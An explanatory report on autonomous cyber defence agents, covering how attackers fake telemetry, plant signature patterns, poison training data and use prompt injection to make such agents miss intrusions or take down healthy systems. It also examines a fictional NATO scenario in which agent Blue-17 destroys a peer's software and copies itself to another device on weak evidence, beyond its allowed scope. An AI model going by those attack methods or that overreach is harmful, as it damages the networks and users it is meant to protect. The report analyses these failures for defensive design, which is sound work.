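# Keeping Autonomous Cyber Defence Agents Safe When Attackers Manipulate Their Inputs

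## How a defence agent decides, and how an attacker can influence it

An autonomous cyber defence agent is software that observes a computer network, decides whether an attack is under way and carries out a response itself. It might block an internet address, cut a laptop off from the rest of the network or disable a user's account. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) calls such an agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". Most security software raises an alert and leaves the response to the organisation's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the network.

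That difference creates the safety problem. A false alarm from a monitoring tool wastes an analyst's time, but an agent that acts on a false alarm can take a working server offline. Much of the agent's information also comes from the attackers it is meant to stop. Anyone who can reach a company's web server can add lines to its log by sending it requests, so an attacker writes part of the evidence the agent uses to judge the attack.

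### The decision cycle

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department tries to log in to several other machines at two in the morning, fails, and then connects to an address that nobody in the company has contacted before. The agent learns of this through telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements, traces and alerts it receives.

The agent cannot tell for certain from these records whether the laptop is compromised, meaning that an attacker controls it. An employee working late may have forgotten a password, or a backup program may have moved to a new server. The agent therefore estimates how likely it is that the machine is compromised, in the simplest case as a single probability *p*, and updates the estimate as telemetry arrives. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) treats the whole task as a control problem in which the true state of the network is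 hidden. The controller holds a belief state (a probability for each state the network might be in) and tries to stop attacks quickly while keeping services running.

The agent then chooses a response. In the design Kott describes, which grew out of a NATO research project, a planner proposes one or more courses of action from a set of known responses. A selector compares them with the agent's goals and the network's constraints, removes steps that do not fit and adds precautionary ones. When there is no time for this, the agent uses simple rules that tie a condition directly to an action.

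The agent then carries out the plan and checks whether each step finished and whether the network changed as expected. For the laptop, it would isolate the machine, confirm that the command went through and check whether the strange login attempts stop. New telemetry then starts the next round. But the agent learns the result of its response from the same kind of records as before, and a lack of suspicious activity after an isolation can mean either that the attacker has left or that they have only paused.

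### Response actions

A response action is any change the agent makes to the network. In a 2023 study with the Alan Turing Institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the possible actions using the OpenC2 command vocabulary, which includes deny, contain, stop, redirect, delete and restore. The vocabulary defines what each command does, but judging whether an action is safe also requires knowing what else would stop working and how hard the change would be to undo.

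| Response action | What it disrupts | How easily the defender can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data from a machine | Very little; some extra load | Nothing to reverse |
| Block an address | All traffic with that address, including harmless users who share it | Removing the rule takes seconds; lost connections stay lost |
| Stop a process | The service that the process provided, and unsaved work | A restart is usually quick; the contents of memory are gone |
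| Quarantine a file | Any program that needs the file | Easy, as long as the file itself survives intact |
| Disable an account | One person's work, or every automated job that uses the account | Quick, unless the account belongs to the administrator who would reverse it |
| Isolate a machine | Everything the machine provides to others | Quick if a management connection stays open; otherwise someone must go to the machine |
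| Restore a server from a backup | The service during the restoration, and all changes since the backup | Hard; recent data is gone unless someone copied it first |
| Delete data or software | Whatever depended on it | Impossible without a backup |

A response can cause lasting harm even when the defender can easily undo the setting it changed. The defender can remove a firewall rule in seconds, but that does not recover the orders customers could not place while it was active. The target matters as much as the command, because an isolation command that stops one person's work when applied to a laptop can stop the whole company when applied to the server that checks everybody's passwords. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the number and importance of the machines, accounts and services that a response can affect.

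Kott accepts that no design removes the risk entirely. The agent may break the computer it protects or delete important data, and he likens it to a robot that has to carry a chain saw. He says users must weigh this harm against the losses they would suffer if the agent did nothing, but he finds this answer "not fully comforting".

### What the attacker can reach

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. It is usually written π(a|o), the probability that the agent takes action *a* given observation *o*. For a hand-written rule, the probabilities are all 0 or 1. For example, the rule may always block an address after a hundred failed logins in a minute. A policy learned from data may instead assign a probability of 0.7 to isolation and 0.3 to waiting. The observation *o* usually summarises recent history, not just the latest alert.

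An attacker can change the agent's action by changing *o*, without breaking into the agent or altering its code. Attackers can often do this because *o* consists partly of traces of their own activity.

An attacker may want the agent to ignore a real attack or to respond harmfully to a false or exaggerated one. In the first case, the intrusion looks like ordinary work, so the agent leaves it alone. In the second, the agent cuts off a healthy machine or blocks real customers, causing a self-inflicted denial of service, which is an outage caused by the defender's own response. Designers cannot fix both failures by adjusting the agent's caution, because with the same quality of evidence, an agent that hesitates more will cause fewer outages but miss more intrusions.

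Adversarial input is anything an attacker places in an agent's observations or training data to change its decisions. The most direct kind is activity that creates misleading evidence. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, describes one example. Attackers may add words that suggest an approved security test to the string by which their software identifies itself to a web server, which could lead an agent to miss the attack. The FBI also advises defenders in the notice to vet suspicious addresses before blocking them. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used last month may now belong to a harmless business. An agent that blocks everything on an old list will therefore cause some outages even when no one is deceiving it.

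An attacker who can alter an agent's training data may corrupt the policy itself, so that the agent later responds wrongly even to accurate telemetry. The danger lasts longest in agents that keep learning after installation, as Kott's design does. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists a related risk, memory poisoning, in which false entries get into the information an agent carries from one task to the next. There is little public evidence of real cases. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* says that criminals manipulate data to change how AI models behave, but this claim is about AI systems in general, not defence agents.

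Attackers can also influence agents built on a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can operate other software, through prompt injection. This means placing text in the model's input that steers it away from its assigned task. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that retrieve logs, connect events across systems and begin containing an attack in near real time. To do this, the agents read text that the attacker may have written. A language model may follow a sentence in a username field as an instruction, which a program that only counts failed logins would not do. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. This shows that criminals are using the technique, but the figure covers AI tools of all kinds. Researchers have measured the effect on security agents separately.

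### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, and no real network lies behind them. Let *L* be the loss that isolating the laptop avoids if it is compromised, and *C* the cost of isolating it if it is clean. With probability *p* that the laptop is compromised, isolation has an expected benefit of *pL* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It pays when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to

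*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Let *L* be 80 and *C* be 20, so the threshold is 20/100, or 0.2. On an ordinary night *p* is 0.05. Isolation would then have an expected benefit of 4 and an expected harm of 19, so the agent does not isolate the laptop. If an attacker creates false evidence that raises *p* to 0.3, the expected benefit rises to 24 and the expected harm falls to 14. The agent then isolates a clean laptop, even though it has applied its decision rule correctly.

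Suppose the target is a critical server whose isolation would cost 400. With *L* still at 80, the threshold is 400/480, or about 0.83. With the same false evidence, *p* is 0.3, so isolating the server has an expected benefit of 24 and an expected cost of 280, and the agent does not isolate it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a measure of how much evidence this takes. Written with odds, it is

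new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if compromised ÷ probability of the evidence if clean).

Raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.3 changes the odds from 1:19 to 3:7, a factor of about 8. Reaching the server's threshold from the same starting point takes a factor of 95. The weakness is that an agent normally gets this factor from past data, in which strange logins were rare on clean machines because nobody was staging them. Once an attacker can stage them at will, they are no longer rare on clean machines, and the true factor may be close to 1 while the agent still multiplies the odds by 8.

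Because the server's threshold is high, an intruder who really does control it escapes isolation as long as *p* stays below 0.83. A critical server doesn't always have a high threshold, however, because an attack on it usually does more damage too, which raises *L*. If *L* were 1,600 instead of 80, the threshold would return to 0.2, and the false evidence would again trigger isolation, but this time the defender would lose 400. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *L*. In practice, an agent also has milder choices at *p* = 0.3, such as collecting more data or blocking one connection, each with its own smaller *C*. Some of Hammar's response strategies use threshold rules of this kind.

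### Speed and the cost of waiting

When evidence is doubtful, a defence agent can wait for more or ask a person. The risk of delay depends on how fast the attacker moves. One common measure is breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first foothold and the move to another machine. CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. These figures come from the company's own observations, and it sells defences against such attacks.

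Other evidence from late 2026 supports this. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a freely available tool that uses language-model agents to carry out intrusions. Some of these intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. Microsoft found that AI had cut the time attackers need to find passwords, move between machines and steal data from days to minutes, though it said none of the methods was new (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). In November Google described what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a person. The system compared the code of popular software before and after a fix, inferred the flaw, wrote a program to exploit it and launched the program (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking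 hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

These figures measure different things. An analyst could look at an alert within three hours, but not within 27 seconds. *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks* (Kinchlow, 2026) reports, from research that Google cited, that eleven organisations were compromised in 26 seconds. That figure shows how many victims an attacker can reach at once, not how far the attacker got inside each. Google's analysts found that the current tools "trade stealth for velocity" (quoted in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic, 2026) and leave traces that make them easier to catch, but the analysts expect the tools to become stealthier. For now, a defender may find it easier to notice such an attack than to respond in time.

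Delay also raises the threshold for isolation in the laptop example. Suppose that after half an hour the attacker has copied most of the files, so isolation would now avoid a loss of 20 instead of 80. The threshold rises from 0.2 to 20/40, or 0.5, which means an agent that waited to become more certain now needs much more certainty to justify isolating the laptop.

Another of Kott's reasons for letting the agent act alone is that malware may cut or falsify the connection between a machine and the people who monitor it remotely, so that nobody can be consulted in time. But an agent that acts within seconds also leaves an analyst no time to notice that somebody staged the evidence against the laptop. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Turing Institute did not recommend autonomy everywhere, because some defences already work well enough and speed is not always what limits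 the defender.

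## Automatic blocking and the first agent designs, to 2023

Security software used fixed rules to respond to attacks within seconds long before anyone designed an agent that weighs evidence. Outsiders could exploit those rules to use the software against its owner.

### Rules and playbooks

An intrusion detection system compares network traffic or log entries with known signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds a match. An intrusion prevention system sits in the path of the traffic, so it can also act on the match by dropping a suspicious packet (a small unit of network data) or refusing everything from the same address. According to *Understanding Modern Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017), blocking the addresses and ports involved is the simplest response. Some systems have a firewall or router do the blocking. Others notify a management system, which can query the affected machine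 before acting.

By January 1998, most commercial detection systems had some ability to respond to attacks automatically, according to *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998). They could close connections or change a router's filter list, and customers could add their own response programs to systems that only raised alarms.

A playbook extends the rule from a single action to a workflow. *Cyber Autonomy* (Ko, 2020) describes playbooks as "hardcoded heuristics which script responses according to triggers". One example is a prepared response to an unknown source running a port scan, a systematic check of which services a machine offers. Ko puts these workflows in the second of four phases on the way to full autonomy.

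In the terms of the laptop example, a fixed rule does not estimate *p* or compare *C* with *L*. Its author made that trade-off in advance, for every machine and every time the condition might hold. An administrator or an attacker can read the rule and predict exactly what it will do.

### How outsiders provoke a response

Suppose a rule blocks any address that sends a certain kind of suspicious traffic. An outsider who can guess the condition and produce matching telemetry controls when the rule blocks an address. If they can also make the telemetry show someone else's address as the source, they can choose who gets blocked.

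A rule that blocks an address because of a single packet can cut off a customer who sent nothing, because source addresses can be forged. Every packet carries its sender's address, but the sending machine fills in that field and can enter a false one. Network operators can filter out packets whose claimed origin cannot be right, a practice called source address validation, but not all of them do. *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* (2020) presents a method for finding networks that let such packets in.

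Replies go to the forged address rather than to the forger, so the forger normally cannot complete an exchange that depends on an answer. This makes a rule that counts only completed connections harder to abuse with forged addresses. Administrators can also let blocks expire and exempt the addresses the business depends on, but an attacker who takes over an exempt machine will not be blocked.

Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could fool countermeasures into acting against legitimate use, often without anyone noticing. They also showed that the evidence behind a response may be false, because a detection system elsewhere on the network sees only copies of packets and has to guess how the receiving machine will treat them. An attacker can insert data that only the detector sees by sending packets that it accepts and the machine rejects, or hide part of an attack in packets that the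 detector rejects and the machine accepts. They tested four of the most popular commercial products and found all four vulnerable to both techniques and to attacks that disabled the detector. Because of insertion, a detector that can also respond may act on an event that never took place on the machine it protects.

Antivirus software is a better-measured case. It compares files with signatures, many of which are short byte sequences taken from known malware, and may quarantine or delete a harmless file that contains one. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, studied four commercial scanners and the open-source scanner ClamAV, using 9,969 malware samples that all five detected. On average, simple byte patterns could approximate 38% of the signatures they derived. Several patterns matched text strings or traces of packaging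 software that had little to do with the malware's behaviour.

The researchers then placed such patterns in harmless programs. On average across the five scanners, about 68% of the patterns still raised an alarm. The share ranged from 23% to 95%, and the scanner with the lowest share usually considered where in the file the pattern appeared. Much of the weakness therefore came from careless signatures, which vendors can improve without giving up automatic removal.

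In three demonstrations, a remote sender with no access to the victim's disk caused a scanner to remove or block a log of failed logins, a user's stored e-mail and a browser's cookie file. Each file holds text that outsiders supply. Losing the login log can also disable other automatic defences that read it to stop password guessing. The method works only if the scanner quarantines files without asking the user, which was the default in several products.

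Wressnegger and colleagues suggest exempting some files from quarantine and applying each signature only to the type of file it concerns. In the longer term, they want scanners to check that a pattern is part of working malicious code. An application can also keep data from different senders in separate files, although a separate file for every failed login would be impractical. A gateway that used the same signatures as the machines behind it could filter out the planted patterns, but the organisation would then have to buy all its scanners from one vendor, since only 8% of the signatures matched patterns that more than one product detected.

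Letting software write the rules does not solve the problem. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, examined systems that produce their own signatures to stop new worms (programs that spread from machine to machine). In an allergy attack, the attacker gets such a system to produce a signature that matches legitimate traffic, which the network then blocks. In a later paper, Chung and Mok argued that testing each new signature on a collection of normal traffic first fails to prevent this when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they devised two attacks that the test cannot stop. The damage also lasts longer than a single provoked block, because the attacker has changed the policy.

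### The price of automatic repair

A defence can also do harm when nobody deceives it, because repairing a system can interrupt it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, designed its Cyber Grand Challenge to account for this disruption. In the final in August 2016, seven computer systems searched for flaws in a set of programs, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies without human help. Ko credits the contest with proving that such autonomy was feasible.

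For each program in each round, DARPA's scoring multiplied three factors (a constant is left out here):

score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability was 1 for a program that kept all its functions and its speed, and it fell towards 0 if a repair broke functions or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the system broke into more rivals. Installing a repair also took the program out of service for a round.

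Under these rules, a repair could raise a program's score only if a rival would otherwise break into it. For example, if evaluation stays at 1 and a repair lowers availability to 0.9, the repaired program earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points a round. If a rival breaks into the unrepaired program in every round, that program earns 1 point a round. The repair then loses 1 point during the round out of service and makes that up within two further rounds. If no rival has found a working attack, the unrepaired program earns 2 points a round. The repair then loses 2 points at once and 0.2 in every later round, and it never makes up the loss unless an attack appears. A repair that pushed availability below 0.5 would score worse than leaving the program open to a break-in every round.

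Before fixing a flaw, a system therefore had to judge how likely somebody was to exploit it (*p* in the laptop example). The contest simplified this decision by treating an hour's downtime as equally bad for every program. Ko points out that real software has complex dependencies, and that nobody should abruptly shut down the software running a nuclear power plant. Organisations took an average of 39 days to patch a vulnerable system in 2018, according to figures Ko cites, and part of that delay comes from the need to keep such systems running.

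The best-known accident with defensive software happened later, on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC the company sent new detection data to computers running Windows. The data referred to a twenty-first input value, but the software supplied only twenty, and trying to read the missing one crashed the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many could not start up properly to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone reported about 7,000 cancelled flights over five days.

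The outage was so widespread because the same program ran with the same privileges on millions of machines, which received the same faulty data within minutes of one another. No attacker took part, and the software had not mistaken innocent activity for an intrusion. CrowdStrike later promised to release this kind of data in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive it. Sending a new policy to thousands of defence agents at once would carry a similar risk.

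### NATO's design

A month after the DARPA final, a NATO research group, IST-152, began work on an agent for military systems. The agent was meant to find and defeat malware that had already entered a system, whereas the DARPA systems looked for flaws in software. The group held a workshop in Prague in October 2017 and published its architecture in March 2018. Kott's book followed in 2023.

*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) proposes such agents for vehicles, weapons and deployed command systems, which may have no working radio link and no security specialist on board. It leaves office systems and other well-connected, less critical systems to ordinary SOCs. The workshop report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), places agents on a scale from preprogrammed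 agents that answer specified stimuli with preset actions, much like the playbooks above, to systems that plan and learn. The NATO group was aiming for systems that plan and learn.

The fullest description is in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019). It expands the decision cycle described earlier into five functions and shows most of them in use through an example. Infected maintenance equipment passes malware to a parked military vehicle, where an agent guards each of the main computer systems.

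*Sensing and world state identification* gathers data about the vehicle's systems and the agent itself, then compares the data with learned patterns of trouble. In the example, an agent detects that the vehicle's management system has started probing other systems for open services.

*Planning and action selection* ranks possible responses by factors such as cost, risk and how long they take to work. *Collaboration and negotiation* lets the agent exchange information with other agents, a command centre or a human operator and agree on a joint response. The agent in the management system puts the others on alert. When malware changes a file in a second system, the agent guarding the radio refuses all configuration changes made without special privileges.

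*Action execution* carries out the chosen plan and adjusts it if a step fails or has the wrong effect. The agents in the example isolate their systems from one another and start diagnostics. *Learning* revises the agent's knowledge using feedback from its actions, its own functioning and its surroundings.

The example is an easy case because the vehicle is parked and its crew loses little when the agents isolate its systems. A false alarm would do far more harm on a mission, where Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might have to carry on with degraded systems or restore the vehicle with hardly any human help.

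Guarino, Komárková and Rowell worked out a much smaller agent, which the architecture document reprints. It manages honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to attract attackers, and it learns from a numerical reward:

*R* = *a* × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + *b* × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + *c* × (justified calls for help ÷ false calls for help).

The designers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The last term discourages the agent from raising the alarm for nothing. But the formula has no term for service that users lose, although the design optionally lets the agent stop real servers. An agent trained on this reward would have no direct reason to avoid a self-inflicted denial of service. (Researchers have since trained many defenders by reinforcement learning, and their choice of reward matters in the same way.)

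### Safeguards against destructive action

The architecture lets the agent delete or quarantine software and data without asking, but only within specified rules of engagement and only on the computer where it runs. The architecture also requires a way to assess the risks and benefits of such actions. A human controller must be able to observe, direct and change what the agent does whenever communication allows, and the agent must give the controller data for judging whether to trust it. The agent may copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional circumstances specified in advance.

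Theron and colleagues add that, as a last resort, an agent in difficulty could call a human supervisor, move elsewhere, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself. Whether each option is safe depends on the attack. For example, an attacker who can trigger self-destruction can use it to remove the agent.

At the Prague workshop, Thomas and Drašar considered how to limit the new kinds of error that agents would bring to critical systems. Engineers might learn enough about machine learning to prove the range of an agent's possible behaviour, or develop tests broad enough to give informal assurance. They might also install several versions of an agent and take the action that most of them choose.

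Voting works well against independent errors. If each of three versions errs in 10% of cases, independently of the others, at least two err in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. Adversarial input makes errors less independent, because three versions that read the same false log entry may well make the same mistake. The error rate then stays near 10%, and the unanimous vote makes the wrong answer look more certain. To gain much from voting, the designers would need to give the versions different sources of telemetry as well as different code.

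The NATO researchers partly disagreed about the role people should play. Theron and colleagues list calling a supervisor as one of the things that make an agent safe. Kott, writing in 2023, accepts such a call in exceptional cases but doubts that people should step in while the agent is acting. He compares them to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears, and who is probably out of practice and less alert than the car. He thinks cyber defence suits people even less than driving, because events are too short and too numerous. Kott would have people set the agent's goals and constraints, choose its training data and test it beforehand, then review its behaviour and adjust it afterwards.

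The analogy fits a response that must come within seconds, but it is less apt for restoring a server from a backup. A restore may take hours, and a supervisor could approve it before it starts. Kott himself wants a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth between the agent and a remote centre.

### Blue-17 and the invalid reply

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) includes a fictional scenario that tests several of these safeguards. An agent called Blue-17 defends one battlefield device, perhaps a phone. Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend others nearby, and a command node coordinates all three. The enemy malware is called Red-35. The times in the scenario only illustrate the order of events.

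| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 monitors network traffic and logs |
| 0.1 | Red-35 enters the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and predicts a probable compromise |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer from the node, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 | Both peers receive the request |
| 10 | No reply has reached Blue-17, which decides to act alone |
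| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23, and Blue-17 judges it invalid |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself to Blue-23's device |

Blue-17 asks for confirmation before taking any destructive action against Red-35. When none comes, it moves the suspected malware into a honeypot and monitors it, because its assessment is uncertain. If the assessment is wrong, this would be easier to undo than deletion.

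Its treatment of Blue-23 is much rougher. The late reply's digital signature, a code that should show who sent the message, is invalid. Blue-17 concludes that its peer "may be compromised". In the next step of the scenario the compromise is an established fact, though no new evidence has arrived. Blue-17 does not request the message again or consult Blue-19 or the command node, although it had tried to consult all of them about Red-35.

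An invalid signature shows that something is wrong with a message, but the supposed sender may not be compromised. Interference may have damaged the message on the way, which is plausible when the enemy is contesting communications, or someone else may have sent it in Blue-23's name. Checking signatures can also miss a real compromise, because an attacker who controls Blue-23 and its secret key could send a reply with a valid signature.

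By Bayes' rule, the probability that Blue-23 is compromised depends heavily on these alternatives. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this probability was 0.05 before the reply, that a compromised peer's reply has an invalid signature in 60% of cases, and that interference spoils 10% of a healthy peer's replies. The invalid reply then multiplies the odds of compromise by 6, from 1:19 to 6:19, and the probability rises to 0.24. If the enemy can also send messages in Blue-23's name, invalid replies become common whether or not Blue-23 is healthy, so the factor approaches 1 and the probability stays near 0.05. Either probability might justify ignoring Blue-23 for a while, but both are weak grounds for destroying it.

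The scenario also assumes that Blue-17 is the healthy agent. De Lucia and colleagues require hardware to separate the agent from the operating system it protects, so that malware there cannot deceive or disable it. But Blue-23 should have had the same protection, and in the scenario it failed. Blue-17 can replace Blue-23 because the software that manages agents on the other device accepts Blue-17's cryptographic credentials. If the enemy had captured Blue-17 instead, the same credentials might have let it replace healthy agents one after another.

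Blue-17's last two steps also conflict with the architecture document, which reprints the scenario as an appendix. The document's introduction allows an agent to take destructive action only on its own computer, but Blue-23 runs on another device. De Lucia and colleagues recognise part of the danger. They suggest that a certain number of devices should have to agree before an agent may copy itself to a new one, and that an agent that leaves its intended network should be removed or destroy itself. They call for a way to manage trust between devices and for a detector with few false alarms. They also note that Blue-17 should never learn from experience that asking the command node is pointless, since it would then drop a safeguard just because the safeguard had seldom helped.

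### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Kott first argued in a military setting that users must weigh the harm an agent may do against the loss from inaction. The architecture document compares the risk of a broken computer or lost data with the "death or destruction caused by the enemy", and Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, makes the same argument about the US Army's future networks. By 2023 Kott was also applying the argument to self-driving cars and industrial robots, and he described the possible losses in more general terms.

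The comparison is sound, but a large loss from inaction does not make it safe to act on weak evidence. In the laptop example, with *C* at 20, raising *L* from 80 to 980 lowers the threshold for isolation from 0.2 to 0.02. The agent would then isolate the laptop even on an ordinary night, when *p* is 0.05, without an attacker having to fake any evidence. On a battlefield, *C* may also be very large, because a vehicle that loses its radio or steering may be lost with its crew. Kott's argument is a reason to build an agent that can act, but it leaves open how the agent should estimate *p*, *C* and *L* when an opponent is manipulating the evidence.

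The architecture does not close that gap. It specifies the functions, the information that passes between them, the order in which they work, and what should happen when a step fails. The data stores behind them are largely hypotheses about what the agent would need to know. The architecture requires an assessment of risks and benefits but gives no general method for measuring either. The designers had not yet studied how to revise a response plan while it is running, or how several agents should agree on a joint one. The overview leaves the rules for exchanging messages, negotiating and raising alarms to later research, though other chapters explore possible approaches. It does not describe how the agent would monitor its own security, so it gives no way to determine which of Blue-17 and Blue-23 was compromised.

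In 2018 Kott wrote that an agent able to operate intelligently on a real battlefield was beyond the AI of the time. It would have to learn quickly from a few observations, some of them planted by the enemy, on hardware with limited power. The 2023 book describes a prototype, AICAproto21, built from open-source components. It responded to an indication of an attack with a defensive action, but this did not show that it could tell whether the indication was true.

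## Defenders trained by reinforcement learning, from 2018

While the NATO group was still specifying its agent, researchers in Australia began training defenders by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its policy so that better-scoring actions become more likely. Designers no longer have to write a rule for every attack, but they do have to express the trade-off between intrusions and outages as a numerical reward. The agent also learns only from situations that arise in training. An attacker may be able to exploit a mistake in the reward or in the range of training situations.

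### How a blue agent learns

An untrained agent makes thousands of bad choices, so it practises on a simulated network, where a red agent plays the attacker and a blue agent the defender. Many researchers use a simulator called the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). Its best-known scenario is CAGE 2, from the second in a series of public contests. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the scenario in detail.

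The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines and supports a factory. Office computers sit in one part, company servers in another, and the operational server that keeps the factory running in a third. The red agent starts with root access, meaning full administrator control, on one office computer. It then has to find other machines, break into them and gain root access there until it reaches the operational server, where it can disrupt the factory's work.

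According to *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, the blue agent receives a level of suspicious activity (none, a scan or a break-in) and an estimate of the intruder's access (none, ordinary user, root or unknown) for each machine. That makes 12 combinations per machine and about 100 trillion for the whole network, although many never occur. The policy is therefore a neural network, which can respond to combinations it never met in training, but people cannot read it as they would a playbook.

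At each step the blue agent picks one of 145 actions. *Monitor* surveys the whole network and *Sleep* does nothing. The other 143 are eleven commands that the agent can aim at any of the 13 machines:

- *Analyse* inspects one machine closely.
- *Remove* deletes the intruder's programs, but fails if the intruder already has root access.
- *Restore* returns a machine to a clean state and evicts any intruder, but interrupts whatever the machine was doing.
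- Eight decoy commands set up fake services. Setting one up takes the blue agent a single step, and the red agent usually needs at least two to discover the trick.

Most contestants trained their agents with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. After a batch of practice, the algorithm compares how well each action turned out with how well the agent expected to do. It then changes the neural network to increase

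min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*),

averaged over the batch. Here *A* is how much better than expected the action turned out, and *ρ* is its new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" function holds *ρ* between the two limits, which keeps the policy from changing too far in one update. Suppose the agent chose *Restore* with probability 0.10, it turned out well, and *ε* is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the formula, but raising it further in that update gains nothing. Meijer's defender went through four million steps of practice.

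### The reward and needless restorations

After every step in CAGE 2, the blue agent receives the reward

*R* = −0.1(*H* − 1) − *S* − *B* − 10*I*.

| Term | What it counts | Why it costs points |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Ordinary machines on which the red agent has root access | The intruder can use them to go further. The formula subtracts 1 because the blue agent cannot clear the machine where the attack began |
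| *S* | Servers on which the red agent has root access | Servers matter more, so each costs ten times as much as an ordinary machine |
| *B* | 1 if the blue agent used *Restore*, otherwise 0 | Restoring a machine interrupts its service |
| *I* | 1 if the red agent disrupted the operational server, otherwise 0 | This is the outcome the defender most needs to prevent |

Suppose the blue agent restores a machine, and the red agent still has root access on three ordinary machines and one server at the end of the step. The reward is −0.1 × 2 − 1 − 1 − 0 = −2.2. If that server is the operational one and the red agent also disrupts it, the reward is −12.2. A perfect defender scores 0.

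These weights determine how much evidence the agent needs before it restores a machine. Let *p* be the probability that the red agent will disrupt the operational server in the next step if the server isn't restored. Restoring the server prevents an average loss of 10*p* points but carries a 1-point penalty, so it improves the expected score whenever *p* is above 0.1. (The threshold differs from the one in the laptop example because *Restore* carries the penalty even when the machine is compromised.) The agent loses only 0.1 points a step while an ordinary machine is under the intruder's control. Ignoring the risk that the intruder spreads to other machines, restoring it improves the score if that keeps the intruder out for more than ten steps.

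The formula also applies the same one-point penalty for restoring an office computer as for restoring the server that runs the factory, so it does not account for blast radius. The penalty is also the same whether the restored machine was clean or compromised.

With a penalty of 1 for each restore, an early version of Meijer's defender chose *Restore* nearly half the time, even when the attacker did not have root access. Meijer judged that nobody would accept a defender that constantly took key servers offline, and raised the penalty to 5. By the same arithmetic, the threshold for the operational server rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and an ordinary machine is worth restoring only if the intruder would otherwise stay for 50 steps. The retrained defender scored a perfect 0 in a test with no attack, so it restored nothing. But a higher penalty also gives a real intruder more time, and no single penalty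 suits both the office computer and the factory server.

The contest was unlikely to expose this fault because its evaluation included no ordinary users. Almost every entry scored 0 against a red agent that did nothing. Meijer added simulated users, whose harmless scans also appear in the observations, so the defender had to distinguish those scans from an attack.

### Poisoned training

The Australian experiments used a reward that counted lost service more directly. For *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) emulated a software-defined network with 100 nodes and 172 links. In such a network, a central program controls how traffic flows and can cut off or reconnect any machine. An attacker who already held a few nodes tried to spread to a critical server. At each step the defender could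 isolate and repair a node, reconnect one, move the server elsewhere or do nothing. It lost points for every node that could no longer reach the server, so isolating machines indiscriminately lowered its score.

Without tampering, the best policy preserved fewer nodes when the attacker had mapped more of the network. When the attacker knew 34 nodes, the best policy isolated four nodes and preserved 92 of the 100. When the attacker knew 51, the best policy isolated five and preserved 82.

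Han and colleagues then let the attacker corrupt the training. The defender learned from reports that marked each node as healthy or compromised. At each step, the attacker could make up to two healthy nodes look compromised and up to two compromised nodes look healthy. The attacker had no access to the defender's model, so it trained a substitute on the part of the network it could see and used it to choose false reports that would steer the defender away from its best response.

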